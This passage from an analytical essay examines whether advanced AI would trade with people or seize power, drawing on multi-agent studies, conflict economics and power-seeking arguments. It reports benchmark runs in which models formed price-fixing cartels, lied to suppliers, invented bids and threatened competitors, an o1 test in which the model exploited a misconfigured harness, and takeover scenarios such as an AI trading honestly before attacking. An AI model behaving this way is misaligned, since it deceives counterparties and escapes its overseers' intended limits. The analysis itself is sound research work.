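| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (lead agent and messages) |

The table makes the teams look better than they were, because it shows the best of four kinds, chosen after the results were in. Across all kinds and tasks, teams did 0.3 per cent worse on average than single agents. The tests on software and typed commands used only twenty problems for each combination, so the small differences there mean little.

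The large differences may arise because some tasks are easier to divide than others. In financial analysis, three agents could work at the same time, one on regulation and news, one on company filings and one on operations, before the lead agent combined their findings. In Minecraft crafting, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three turns. A team had one member research the recipe and another check the inventory, although neither job needed a separate agent.

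Teams whose members had no contact did worst overall, with an average success rate of 37.0 per cent, compared with 46.6 per cent for single agents. Kim and colleagues attribute this to agents repeating one another's mistakes with nobody to correct them. They also report that such teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams under a lead agent. Both figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that failures caused. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did.

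Coordination costs rose quickly with the size of the team. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, while a team with a lead agent took 27.7. The formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results is

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

where T is the total number of turns and n the number of agents. Going from three agents to six would nearly triple the number of turns, though six lies outside the range of team sizes behind the formula. In a separate test with up to nine agents, an older Google model did best with seven, and a stronger one reached its peak with fewer. Additional agents also tended to hurt once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. If this holds for newer models, better AI will reduce the gain from teams on any given task, but developers will also set their agents harder ones.

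The fixed budget makes this a fair test of organization but a less fair test of copying. It rules out the advantage of copies, which is that their owner can add hardware and finish sooner. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's experience that its multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat. Valuable work may justify the extra computation, but this shows that even copies of one model need a lot of it to coordinate.

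*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit in building web applications. Token use per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose as coordination came to dominate. Because this is a per-agent measure, it doesn't show whether eight agents built the best or cheapest application.

These teams mostly split up tasks without becoming specialists in Smith's sense. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) separates two ways of enlarging a group of agents: running more in parallel and giving them different roles. The financial analysts had different roles, but the agents that Kim and colleagues used differed only in model size and in the written instructions for their roles. None had spent years training on company filings, as a pin maker spends years on points or heads. When Kim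 and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in teams with a lead agent, the mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the strong model. This comparison tested differences in ability rather than expertise. Kim and colleagues leave open whether agents trained for separate fields, or much larger groups left to organize themselves, would do better.

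## Is trade an alternative to gaining power or a way to gain it?

Specialization is an alternative to making everything oneself, but it can also be a way to accumulate power, because customers usually pay in money, which buys almost anything. An AI system that sold only translations for twenty years could spend the profits on chips, power stations and shares in other companies.

### What money can buy

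Writers on AI often use "power" for three things. General skills, such as planning, persuasion and programming, are useful in many kinds of work. General resources, such as money, energy and chips, help with many goals. Power over others is the ability to make people do things, or stop them, whether or not they agree. Someone can have one of these without the others. For example, a brilliant programmer may be poor, and a prison guard has power over others but earns a modest wage.

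Trade can turn skills into money, and money into more training or other people's labor. An AI has no hands, for example, but it can hire people to do physical work. Latent Space, a podcast on AI, describes Andon Market, a physical store that an AI runs for Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in business. According to Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*, the store's AI, Luna, hired two human employees. An employer has little power over staff who can easily find other jobs, but a lot if it is the only employer in town.

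Tarsney defines a sense in which money is power. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. In his most demanding sense, a new position gives an agent more power if, whatever its preferences, it can now improve on the lottery it would have picked before by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. He proves that any agent that maximizes expected utility, and isn't indifferent between all outcomes, will choose the position with more power, and will even take a risk to get it if the risk is small enough.

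A gift of $6 million would nearly meet this definition, though Tarsney admits that treating money as useful for every goal is a considerable idealization.

One person can gain power in this sense without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each has complete power over the order. If they instead insist on different toppings, one person's power limits another's. Markets avoid many such conflicts because customers who like different bread can each buy the kind they want, but two buyers can't both get the same piece of land.

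### Getting rich within the law

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes giving AI systems legal freedoms even if some of them don't share human goals. They could then pursue their own goals openly, with less reason to deceive people. An AI that wants only paperclips could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. Plotting a takeover would be riskier, because any ally might reveal the plan and the AI could lose everything if the attack failed. Greater skill would also raise its wages, so a very capable AI would have more to gain from honest work.

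Such an AI might also respect the property of people much weaker than itself. *The case for AI property rights* argues that if a group of AIs seized human wealth, each would fear being the next victim, and others would stop working and investing. Any AI that expects newer models to overtake it has another reason to want the property of the weak protected.

People would then live largely on what they own. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* compares these people to the landowning aristocracies that lived on rents before the Industrial Revolution. But those aristocracies also controlled politics, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

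The main objection is that a law-abiding AI could end up owning nearly everything. *It's game over for people if AI gains legal personhood* (2025), an opinion piece, warns that AI quietly accumulating property, contracts and financial assets is a greater threat than AI escaping human control. A reader commenting on *Beyond Control*, an essay in favour of AI rights, expects people to welcome the prosperity AI brings and to object only once the AI economy has outgrown them.

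How long this would take depends on growth rates. If an agent starts with a share s of all wealth and grows at a rate g while everyone else's wealth grows at r, it holds half after

t = ln((1 − s)/s) / ln((1 + g)/(1 + r)) years.

Suppose that it starts with 0.1 per cent and everyone else's wealth grows at 5 per cent a year.

| Agent's yearly growth | Years until it holds half | Years until it holds 99% |
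|---|---|---|
| 10% | 148 | 247 |
| 20% | 52 | 86 |
| 30% | 32 | 54 |
| 50% | 19 | 32 |

In the 30 per cent case, everyone else is nearly five times as rich as at the start by the time the agent's share reaches half. That is a large gain for someone buying bread and medicine. But the agent's share matters more for things in fixed supply, such as land, and in contests over laws or military force, where the result depends on how much each side can spend.

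The table assumes that the agent reinvests everything. If it earns 30 per cent but spends two-thirds of that on paperclips, its wealth grows at 10 per cent and it takes 148 years to reach half. A patient agent would invest first and buy its paperclips later. The table also assumes that other people get little of the growth. If they owned enough of the AI industry for their wealth to grow at 25 per cent, an agent growing at 30 per cent would take 176 years to reach half.

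Demand for what a specialist sells also limits its growth. People don't need enough translations for a translation company to become half the world economy, so the company would have to buy into other industries to keep growing. If it reinvested all its profits, it would stop being a specialist long before it held half of all wealth.

Taxes could limit the agent's share of wealth. If a government took 10 per cent of the agent's wealth each year and gave it to everyone else, an agent earning 30 per cent a year would level off at about 48 per cent of all wealth. At that point, the tax would reduce the agent's share each year by as much as its faster growth increased it. This assumes that people invest the payments at 5 per cent and that the tax doesn't slow the agent's growth.

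But a very rich agent could lobby against such a tax, and if AIs could vote, they might tax land so heavily that people living on savings couldn't keep their land. A reader commenting on *Beyond Control* pointed out that people might also be tempted to confiscate AI wealth. Another replied that people would eventually gain so much from trading with AI that confiscation would be self-defeating. An AI that doubted this argument would see less difference in risk between getting rich lawfully and taking over.

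### Outgrowing the world without conquest

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, argues that a country might come to dominate the world without attacking anyone. His argument doesn't require a permanently higher growth rate, as the previous calculation did, only that growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. If AI and robots could do all work, a country could use its output to make more labor, which would produce more output, and so on. He notes that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration.

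Suppose two countries follow the same growth path and one starts out 50 per cent larger. At today's growth rate of about 3 per cent, the smaller country is some 14 years behind. If growth speeds up until output doubles every two years and the smaller country is still 14 years behind, the leader will be seven doublings ahead. That would make it 128 times as large, with more than 99 per cent of their combined output.

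Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade with one another grow as one bloc. If the United States, with about 25 per cent of world output, stopped trading, the other 75 per cent could outgrow it. To succeed alone, a country would need more than half of world output, and Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly reach that. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If US output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the US share would be about 72 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

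No country can currently make advanced chips on its own, so a sudden end to trade would greatly reduce output. Davidson suggests that output everywhere might fall to a third of its previous level. He thinks a leading country might still accept this loss if its economy were doubling every year or even every week, or might avoid most of it by reducing trade gradually.

He takes the spread of technology more seriously as an objection. In the two-country example, the leader's advantage comes entirely from the follower's 14-year lag. If the follower could copy the leader's technology and cut the lag to one year, the leader would produce only about 1.4 times as much as the follower, or 59 per cent of their combined output. Buyers can take a robot apart to see how it works, and customers who rent an AI model can train their own models on its answers. Davidson cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose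 developers copied and improved on American training methods.

Selling abroad would therefore make the leading country richer but reduce its share of future output, so in this case trade is an alternative to accumulating power. Each firm would still have a reason to sell, so the government would have to forbid many profitable deals. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

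A single company might find it easier to avoid deals that help its rivals, but it would start from a much smaller base. Davidson imagines one with $1 trillion of equipment that doubles every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion, more than the about $400 trillion he estimates for everyone else. He originally considered this scenario plausible but unlikely, and expected equipment to double in about a year soon after AI could do all work. He later added that faster doubling now seemed more plausible to him.

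### Does having goals make an agent seek power?

These routes to dominance matter only if an AI would want to take them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the usual argument into three claims:

1. Certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. They are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

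Thorstad agrees that money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The first claim therefore doesn't establish the second or third. This is a good objection to the idea that an agent would steal, but a weaker one to the idea that it would build up wealth by saving. An agent that would never steal could still come to own half of everything by investing its wages, unless it also cared about how much it left for others.

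Thorstad also criticizes the best-known mathematical argument for power-seeking, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They take any set of rewards for the states an agent can reach and consider every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. Roughly speaking, under most of these shuffles the agent does at least as well by moving to a state that leaves it more options. An agent that is switched off has no options, so most shuffles favour staying on.

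Thorstad first objects that resisting shutdown is different from seeking control over people. Gathering resources might require partners. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could reduce an AI's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

The second objection is that the theorem depends on how one counts states. If the designers replaced the off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent could never leave, the same reasoning would imply that most agents would go there. A market would make the counting just as unreliable, since it offers a huge number of harmless ways to spend money.

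Third, an agent acts on the goals it has, and nobody trains an AI by choosing its goals at random. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he doesn't think he was lucky to avoid the opposite preference. This is the strongest of the three objections, but it doesn't establish which goals training does instil. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it refused. A sensible answer in a chat is weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it ran a business for profit for a year.

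Even agents that want power may want different kinds. An example with four possible outcomes illustrates Tarsney's proof. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one sixth. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster will choose the first position, and an agent that wants only one particular result will choose the second. Among traders, the first agent might buy insurance and use several suppliers, while the second might put all its money into one venture.

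Tarsney thinks near-absolute power would tempt most agents unless they already had very good prospects without it or would have to give up a lot to seek it. Trade improves an agent's prospects without such power, as Barnett hopes, but it can also pay for growth that brings such power within reach.

### What AI agents have done in markets

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the AI agents running the company's real vending machines had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff.

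Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which lost money at first. With newer models, better tools and a rule to check costs before quoting prices, it made a profit in most weeks. Adding an agent that specialized in custom merchandise also helped. Adding a "CEO" agent helped little, because it shared the shopkeeper's weaknesses and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Staff could still trick the agents, and one employee nearly got them to sign an illegal contract for onions.

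Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether more skilled agents make more money when every deal is voluntary. Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with a $100 budget. In the real market, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel markets, Anthropic randomly gave some people a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all four markets, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer for the same item. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

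People rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was neutral. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results from the market where they had Haiku. The participants were volunteers from one company, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But the experiment shows how a more skilled agent can gain wealth through deals that the other side considers fair.

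Other tests show agents trying to turn trade into power over rivals. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an Andon Labs simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines in the same place and can trade with one another. Futurism, a news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that badly needed them.

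Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor its wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." In other business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. An early version of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, made a competitor dependent on its supplies, then threatened to cut them off to dictate the competitor's prices, according to *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on tests that Andon Labs ran.

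Such tactics didn't reliably increase earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than earlier models and showed none of their deceptive or power-seeking behavior, but also earned less. But Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of GPT-5.5, said that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* reports that Fable 5 performed poorly despite its cartels.

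In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record of about $11,182 when running its business alone. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model invented supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds. But TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that it came second in an Arena round that month, with about $7,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made about $3,200. Sol was also an unreliable partner. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

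These tests are poor evidence that AI seeks power by default, because the testers told the agents to make as much money as possible. In the Mythos Preview test, they also told the agents that only the most profitable would keep operating after a year. The tests are better evidence of how agents pursue profit once given that goal. Several agents treated a competitor's dependence on them as something worth trading for.

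## When does taking pay better than trading?

Ricardo's theorem compares trading only with being left alone, so it doesn't show whether someone strong enough to take what they want would do better by trading. A shopkeeper who can seize a rival's shop doesn't need to sell him anything, whereas one who has only cornered the rival's supplies still does. Much of the argument about whether advanced AI would trade with people is about this option of taking instead of trading.

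### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) answers people who expect AI to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that share of the sunlight by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault won't give $77 to a cause that doesn't interest him.

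People might offer an AI something in exchange for sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo, which would work only if Arnault wanted the Oreo that much and couldn't get one cheaper elsewhere. Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's result, but says it doesn't imply that people could use $77 worth of sunlight to produce more of what an AI wants than the AI could. He adds that Ricardo's arithmetic assumes everyone's labor continues to exist, but workers need food, land and light that could be used for something else. He writes that, to Europeans, Native Americans' labor wasn't necessarily worth more than the land they lived on.

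Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015, first issued in 2013) had made a similar point. Expecting AI to keep people around for the gains from trade assumes that it lacks the will or the opportunity to eliminate them and replace them with a better trading partner. People already do something similar when they clear forests to build homes. The survey also describes a less obvious danger, in which AI respects property rights but tricks people into one bad deal after another until they own almost nothing.

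Replacing a partner is worthwhile only if the new one can do what the old one did. In the comments on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one reader called perfect substitution "a very big if", because beating people at a narrowly defined job is not enough to replace them. That objection is fair while AI still needs people for some tasks, but it stops applying once AI no longer needs them.

Another reply, *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, corrects Yudkowsky by pointing out that the theory doesn't apply to horses, because they never chose to trade with their owners and couldn't opt out. The post describes an evil twin of Ricardo, in whose model England conquers Portugal. The English dictator would still use comparative advantage to divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but the Portuguese would have no claim to payment, and what they got to eat would depend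 on the dictator. A party that refused to trade would die, whereas in Ricardo's model it would live on its own output.

The post also says that Ricardo's model implies Europeans could have grown richer by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land. They might have grown richer still by taking it. They did both. Colonists bought furs and deerskins on a large scale, Massachusetts at times accepted Native American shell beads as legal money, and some tribes sold large tracts of land. People still dispute how much this trade mattered compared with the land that settlers took by force or through unfair deals. Either way, a long record of trade didn't protect Native Americans' property once the balance of power had shifted against them.

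Better technology doesn't automatically favour force, because while it can lower the cost of an attack, it also lowers the cost of producing whatever the other side wants in payment. Someone who predicts that an AI will switch from trade to force needs a reason why the cost of force will fall faster. One possible reason is that an attack is a one-time expense, while trade requires repeated payments.

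### The comparison in numbers

Let *a* be the yearly income from an agent's own assets, *t* its yearly gain from trade, and *v* the yearly income it could get from the other side's assets if it seized them. Fighting costs *C* once, including damage, and succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the agent loses everything. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of income a year from now, so one unit a year for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ). Taking pays better than trading when

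p × (a + v)/(1 − δ) − C > (a + t)/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

p > [a + t + (1 − δ) × C] / (a + v).

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent's own assets yield 15 a year, trade yields another 10, the victim's assets would yield 25, and fighting costs 100. The agent then has 25 a year (15 + 10) in peace and 40 a year (15 + 25) after a victory.

| Discount factor | Value of trading for ever | Value of a certain victory, less the cost of fighting | Chance of success above which taking pays |
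|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 125 | 100 | never pays |
| 0.90 | 250 | 300 | 87.5% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 700 | 75% |
| 0.99 | 2,500 | 3,900 | 65% |

A patient agent values future business, but patience can also make taking more attractive. Seized assets yield income for ever, and a single payment of 100 matters less the more the agent cares about the future. However patient the agent is, the required chance of success never falls below 62.5 per cent in this example, because failure costs it 25 a year for ever.

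The answer is sensitive to the other numbers. If the gains from trade were 20 a year instead of 10, or if the agent had to spend 10 a year guarding what it had seized, an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 would not gain by attacking even if it were sure to win. But if an agent whose attack failed lost only its trade and kept its own assets, a 60 per cent chance of winning would be enough to make attacking worthwhile. Losing trade is therefore a much weaker deterrent than losing everything, so the institutions that could impose the larger loss matter a great deal.

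For an agent that is sure to win at no cost, the condition reduces to v > t. It takes the assets if they would yield more in its own hands than it gains by trading with their owner. Yudkowsky makes this point about labor and land. Trading can be better when the owner's skill makes the assets valuable, as with a surgeon and her clinic.

An agent can also trade now and attack later. Suppose its chance of success is 60 per cent today but will be 95 per cent in ten years, and its discount factor is 0.95. Attacking today is worth 380, trading for ever is worth 500, and trading for ten years and then attacking is worth about 596. Ten years of honest trading would therefore be poor evidence of what such an agent will do next.

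### Guns and butter

In that example the chance of success is fixed, but in practice it depends on how much each side spends on weapons. The economics of conflict studies how agents divide their resources between producing things and taking or defending them (Garfinkel and Skaperdas 2007, *Economics of Conflict*). Trygve Haavelmo published an early model of this kind in 1954. Jack Hirshleifer developed the approach from the 1980s on, and later contributors include Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas 2005) sets out the basic models, in which no courts or police enforce contracts.

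In the simplest one, two equal sides dispute something worth T. They spend G₁ and G₂ on guns, and the first side gets the share G₁/(G₁ + G₂). One can read this share either as its chance of winning everything or as its part of a settlement. Its payoff is

T × G₁/(G₁ + G₂) − G₁.

It should buy guns until one more unit brings in exactly what it costs, which happens when

T × G₂/(G₁ + G₂)² = 1.

Since the sides are equal, G₁ = G₂ = T/4. If the prize is worth 100, each side spends 25 on guns, gets 50 and keeps 25, so half the prize goes on weapons even if the sides never fight.

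In a second model, each side chooses between making guns and making "butter", which stands for everything people consume. Both sides' butter goes into a common pool, which they divide according to how many guns each has. Suppose each side has 100 units of resources. Either side can use one unit to make one gun. If it makes butter instead, the more productive side makes 4 units of butter and the other makes 1.

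| | More productive side | Less productive side |
|---|---|---|
| Butter if property is secure | 400 | 100 |
| Resources spent on guns under anarchy | 42 | 83 |
| Butter received under anarchy | 83 | 167 |

Total butter falls from 500 to 250, and the less productive side gets two-thirds of it. The reason is opportunity cost. The productive side gives up 4 units of butter to make a gun and the other side gives up only 1, so the less productive side has a comparative advantage in fighting. Skaperdas points to the peoples of Central Asia, who produced little but repeatedly conquered richer states from Rome to China. He warns against taking the result literally, because it doesn't hold for every way of making butter. But he reports that Francisco Gonzalez found conditions under which a country would turn down a better technology, even a free one, because adopting it would leave the country weaker.

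This result depends on both sides having the same military technology, so it may not reassure people who share a world with a more productive AI. With the figures in the table, the productive side gets more than half the butter if each unit of its resources produces over three times as much fighting power as a unit of the other side's. An AI could well have such a lead, since planning, software and robotics are useful in war as well as in industry.

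How much a lead in weapons improves a side's chance of winning depends on what Hirshleifer called decisiveness. In the usual formula, a side's odds of winning are (G₁/G₂)^m, where G₁ is its number of guns, G₂ is its opponent's, and a higher m means more decisive fighting. A side with twice as many guns wins 67 per cent of the time if m is 1, 80 per cent if m is 2 and 94 per cent if m is 4. In the earlier example, where taking is better than trading if the chance of winning is above 75 per cent, this side would trade if m is 1 and attack if m is 2 or 4.

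Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, concluded that a balance between producing and fighting can last only if the decisiveness of fighting is low enough and everyone earns enough to survive. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, found that when each side consists of many individuals who would prefer to let others fight, the balance can survive even highly decisive fighting, although it becomes easier to upset. Human armies have this free-rider problem, but copies of one AI might not, so Hirshleifer's result may be the better guide to conflicts involving them.

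### Why armed rivals usually settle, and when they don't

Most armed rivals don't fight most of the time, and Skaperdas gives several reasons. War destroys part of what the sides are fighting over. Its outcome is uncertain, and most people dislike large risks. It can also leave the winner with land but nobody to work it, because the workers remain with the loser, who has no land. In each case both sides would do better to divide the disputed resources peacefully, in proportion to their chances of winning.

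Settling doesn't necessarily reduce spending on weapons. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and war would destroy a fifth of it. Two equal sides that expect to fight will each spend 20 on guns, for an average net gain of 20. If they expect to settle in proportion to their guns, each will spend 25, because the prize is larger, for a net gain of 25. They would arm less if the rules for dividing the prize gave less weight to threats.

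Trade can also increase the cost of such a rivalry. Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2011), in *Trade and Insecure Resources*, show that if two countries dispute a resource such as oil, free trade may raise its value so much that the extra spending on arms exceeds the gains from trade. In their model, one or both countries can be better off without trade.

Skaperdas then asks why wars happen at all, and uses an example with two periods. In each period there are 100 units of butter, and each side spends 20 on guns. If they settle, each gets 50 and keeps 30. If they fight, war destroys 20 units and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so its average gain is only 20. But a war today eliminates the loser, and the winner enjoys all 100 units in the second period without needing any guns. Each side can therefore expect 50 in the second period if they fight now, compared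 with 30 if they settle. War is better for both when

20 + 50δ > 30 + 30δ,

which means when δ is greater than one half. If the future goes on for ever instead of ending after the second period, one third is enough.

This result contrasts with a familiar finding about repeated games, that players who value the future cooperate because they fear losing later cooperation. That finding usually assumes that both players will still be around in the next round. If one player can remove the other for good, valuing the future can make fighting more attractive. Skaperdas thinks economists and political scientists underrate this cause of war.

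Both sides in the example would do better still if they could make binding promises to disarm. Each would then get 50 units every period, and a war could not improve on that. They fight because neither can make such a promise. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that is good for both sides fails because one cannot bind itself to keep it later. An AI and a government would have much less reason to fight if each could verify and enforce the other's promises, even if their goals and strength stayed the same.

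### An economy ruled by strength

In Skaperdas's models, agents must use resources to gain strength. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy in which strength requires none. This "jungle" resembles a standard model of a market, except that a ranking by strength replaces ownership. A stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has, without using up any resources. The economy is in equilibrium when no agent both wants to take something from a weaker agent and is able to.

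The outcome is the same as if the agents chose in order of strength. Suppose there are 100 fields. The strongest agent can use 60, and the second and third can use 30 each. The strongest takes 60, the second takes 30 and the third gets the remaining 10.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that under standard assumptions this outcome is efficient, in the economist's sense that nobody can have more of what they want without somebody else having less. Economists often defend competitive markets on the same grounds, so efficiency alone is not a reason to prefer trade to force. In one of their examples, merchants buy houses from a chief who wants only gold. The merchant with the most gold gets his favourite house, the next richest chooses from the rest, and so on. If the chief is weak and the merchants take the houses by force, the houses go to the same people whenever the strongest merchants are also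 the richest, but the chief gets no gold.

The result relies on two large assumptions. The first is that force uses up no resources, which removes the waste found in the guns-and-butter model. Rubinstein defends this by noting that a weaker party who knows he would lose can hand over his goods without a fight. The second is that the basic model starts with a fixed stock of goods, so it doesn't matter that nobody would plant a field that a neighbour could harvest. When Piccione and Rubinstein add production, efficiency is harder to guarantee, because the strongest agent may use up inputs in a way that suits him but leaves needlessly little for the rest.

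The weak survive in the jungle only because the strong have limited wants. If the strongest agent could use all 100 fields, the others would get nothing. Piccione and Rubinstein consider it reasonable to assume that human consumption has limits, though they grant that people's desire for wealth may be unlimited.

Yudkowsky doubts that such limits would hold for AI, because a company that built an AI content with one solar panel would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. He cites a 2024 security test in which an early version of OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a computer that had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the testing system, started a new copy of the target and had it print the secret text. The test shows persistence toward a set goal, which is different from wanting ever more resources. His argument from commercial pressure is stronger,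 but it predicts AI that works hard at what customers pay for, and customers can also pay for AI that stays within limits.

In 1956, Herbert Simon suggested designing agents to "satisfice", or accept any plan that is good enough. Yudkowsky notes, as do Benson-Tilsen and Soares, that a satisficing AI might still decide that building a second AI with unlimited wants is a good enough plan.

### What the resource theorems assume

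Benson-Tilsen and Soares's formal model, which has separate regions and a pool of resources, covers trading, taking and leaving alone with a single rule. They call a course of action in a region a "cheap lunch" if it uses resources but returns all of them and more. Putting up solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. A "free lunch" needs no resources to start with.

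Their first theorem is that if an agent is indifferent to a region and a cheap lunch there doesn't interfere with its best plan elsewhere, then at least one of its best strategies takes the lunch. This is weak on its own, because a strategy that leaves the region alone might be just as good. Their second theorem rules that out when the extra resources make a better plan possible elsewhere.

In this model, buying and seizing can both be "cheap lunches". The agent knows exactly what each action will do and cares only about the final outcome, so neither the risk of failure nor delay affects its choice. With the figures from the worked comparison, it seizes the assets if it has more than about seven years to recover the cost of 100 from the additional 15 a year. Certain success and unlimited patience are the assumptions most favourable to taking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the model to an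 agent with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which people could not stop from covering the land with robotic laboratories.

The theorems also treat additional resources as harmless, on the grounds that an agent can always leave them unused. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the precise condition: if an agent gains new options while every old one stays available, keeps its value and requires no more to carry out than before, the best result it can reach cannot get worse. Acquiring resources in practice often breaks that condition, because it takes time, changes the surroundings and provokes other people. For example, an AI that seizes a power station can no longer sell translations to customers who trust it.

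Caring slightly about people would change the result less than one might hope. The third theorem covers such an agent, but only if the gain elsewhere outweighs that concern. If an AI's satisfaction rose in proportion to its energy, the sunlight that reaches the Earth would increase that satisfaction by less than a billionth, so a very small concern for the Earth could be enough to keep the theorem from applying. But an agent that cares about a region also has a reason to rearrange it. In the toy universe of bits, an agent that gives people's region even a small positive weight turns nearly every bit there into a one or burns it for energy, so people who wanted some of the zeros left alone would lose them.

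## Does conquering an industrial economy pay?

Whether taking pays better than trading depends partly on *v*, the yearly income a taker can get from what it has seized. The earlier examples used invented figures for *v*, but foreign armies occupied several industrial economies in the twentieth century, and those occupations give some idea of its real size.

### What Angell claimed

The English writer Norman Angell (1909), in *The Great Illusion*, argued that a conqueror would gain nothing. In his preface, he describes his argument as "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile", even for a side that wins completely. People often misremember him as saying, shortly before the First World War, that war had become impossible.

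The misreading began early. After war broke out in the Balkans, Angell (1912) opened his reply, *Peace Theories and the Balkan War*, by quoting a jibe about people who say that "the danger of war has become an illusion". In a footnote to the 1913 edition of his main book, he complained that even a British cabinet minister couldn't distinguish between whether something was foolish and whether it was possible. He thought governments would keep arming as long as they believed that conquest paid, so he wanted to change their minds.

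Angell accepted that conquest had once been profitable. Roman armies brought home slaves, and after the Norman Conquest the chiefs shared out the land. But much of a modern country's wealth consists of shares, bonds and bank balances, which have value only while people expect others to honour them. If a German army looted the Bank of England, every English bank would face a run. The panic would spread to Berlin, because German trade depended on London credit, and the German general's own bank balance would vanish.

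A sensible conqueror would therefore leave private property alone, but then it would gain nothing, because the owners would keep what they had. When Germany annexed Alsace after the war of 1870, no German citizen received any Alsatian's property. Angell compared this to multiplying a number by *x* and then dividing it by *x*. Killing the owners wouldn't help either, because the conqueror would destroy its own market.

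As evidence, Angell pointed to the bond market. Belgium's 3 per cent government bonds sold at 96 and Germany's at 82, so investors accepted a return of about 3.1 per cent from Belgium, which had little military power, but wanted about 3.7 per cent from Germany, which had an army of two million. This is weak evidence that armies are useless, because bond prices also depend on how much a government borrows, and Angell himself noted that small states spent less on arms.

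The larger problem with Angell's argument is that a conqueror can do something besides loot the banks or leave everyone's wealth alone. It can respect every title deed and tax the owners heavily. Angell ruled this out, claiming that tribute had become economically impossible and that modern governments spend a territory's taxes in that territory. Before Germany invaded Belgium in August 1914, he wrote that the country might disappear politically tomorrow and "her wealth would remain practically unchanged."

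### Five occupations

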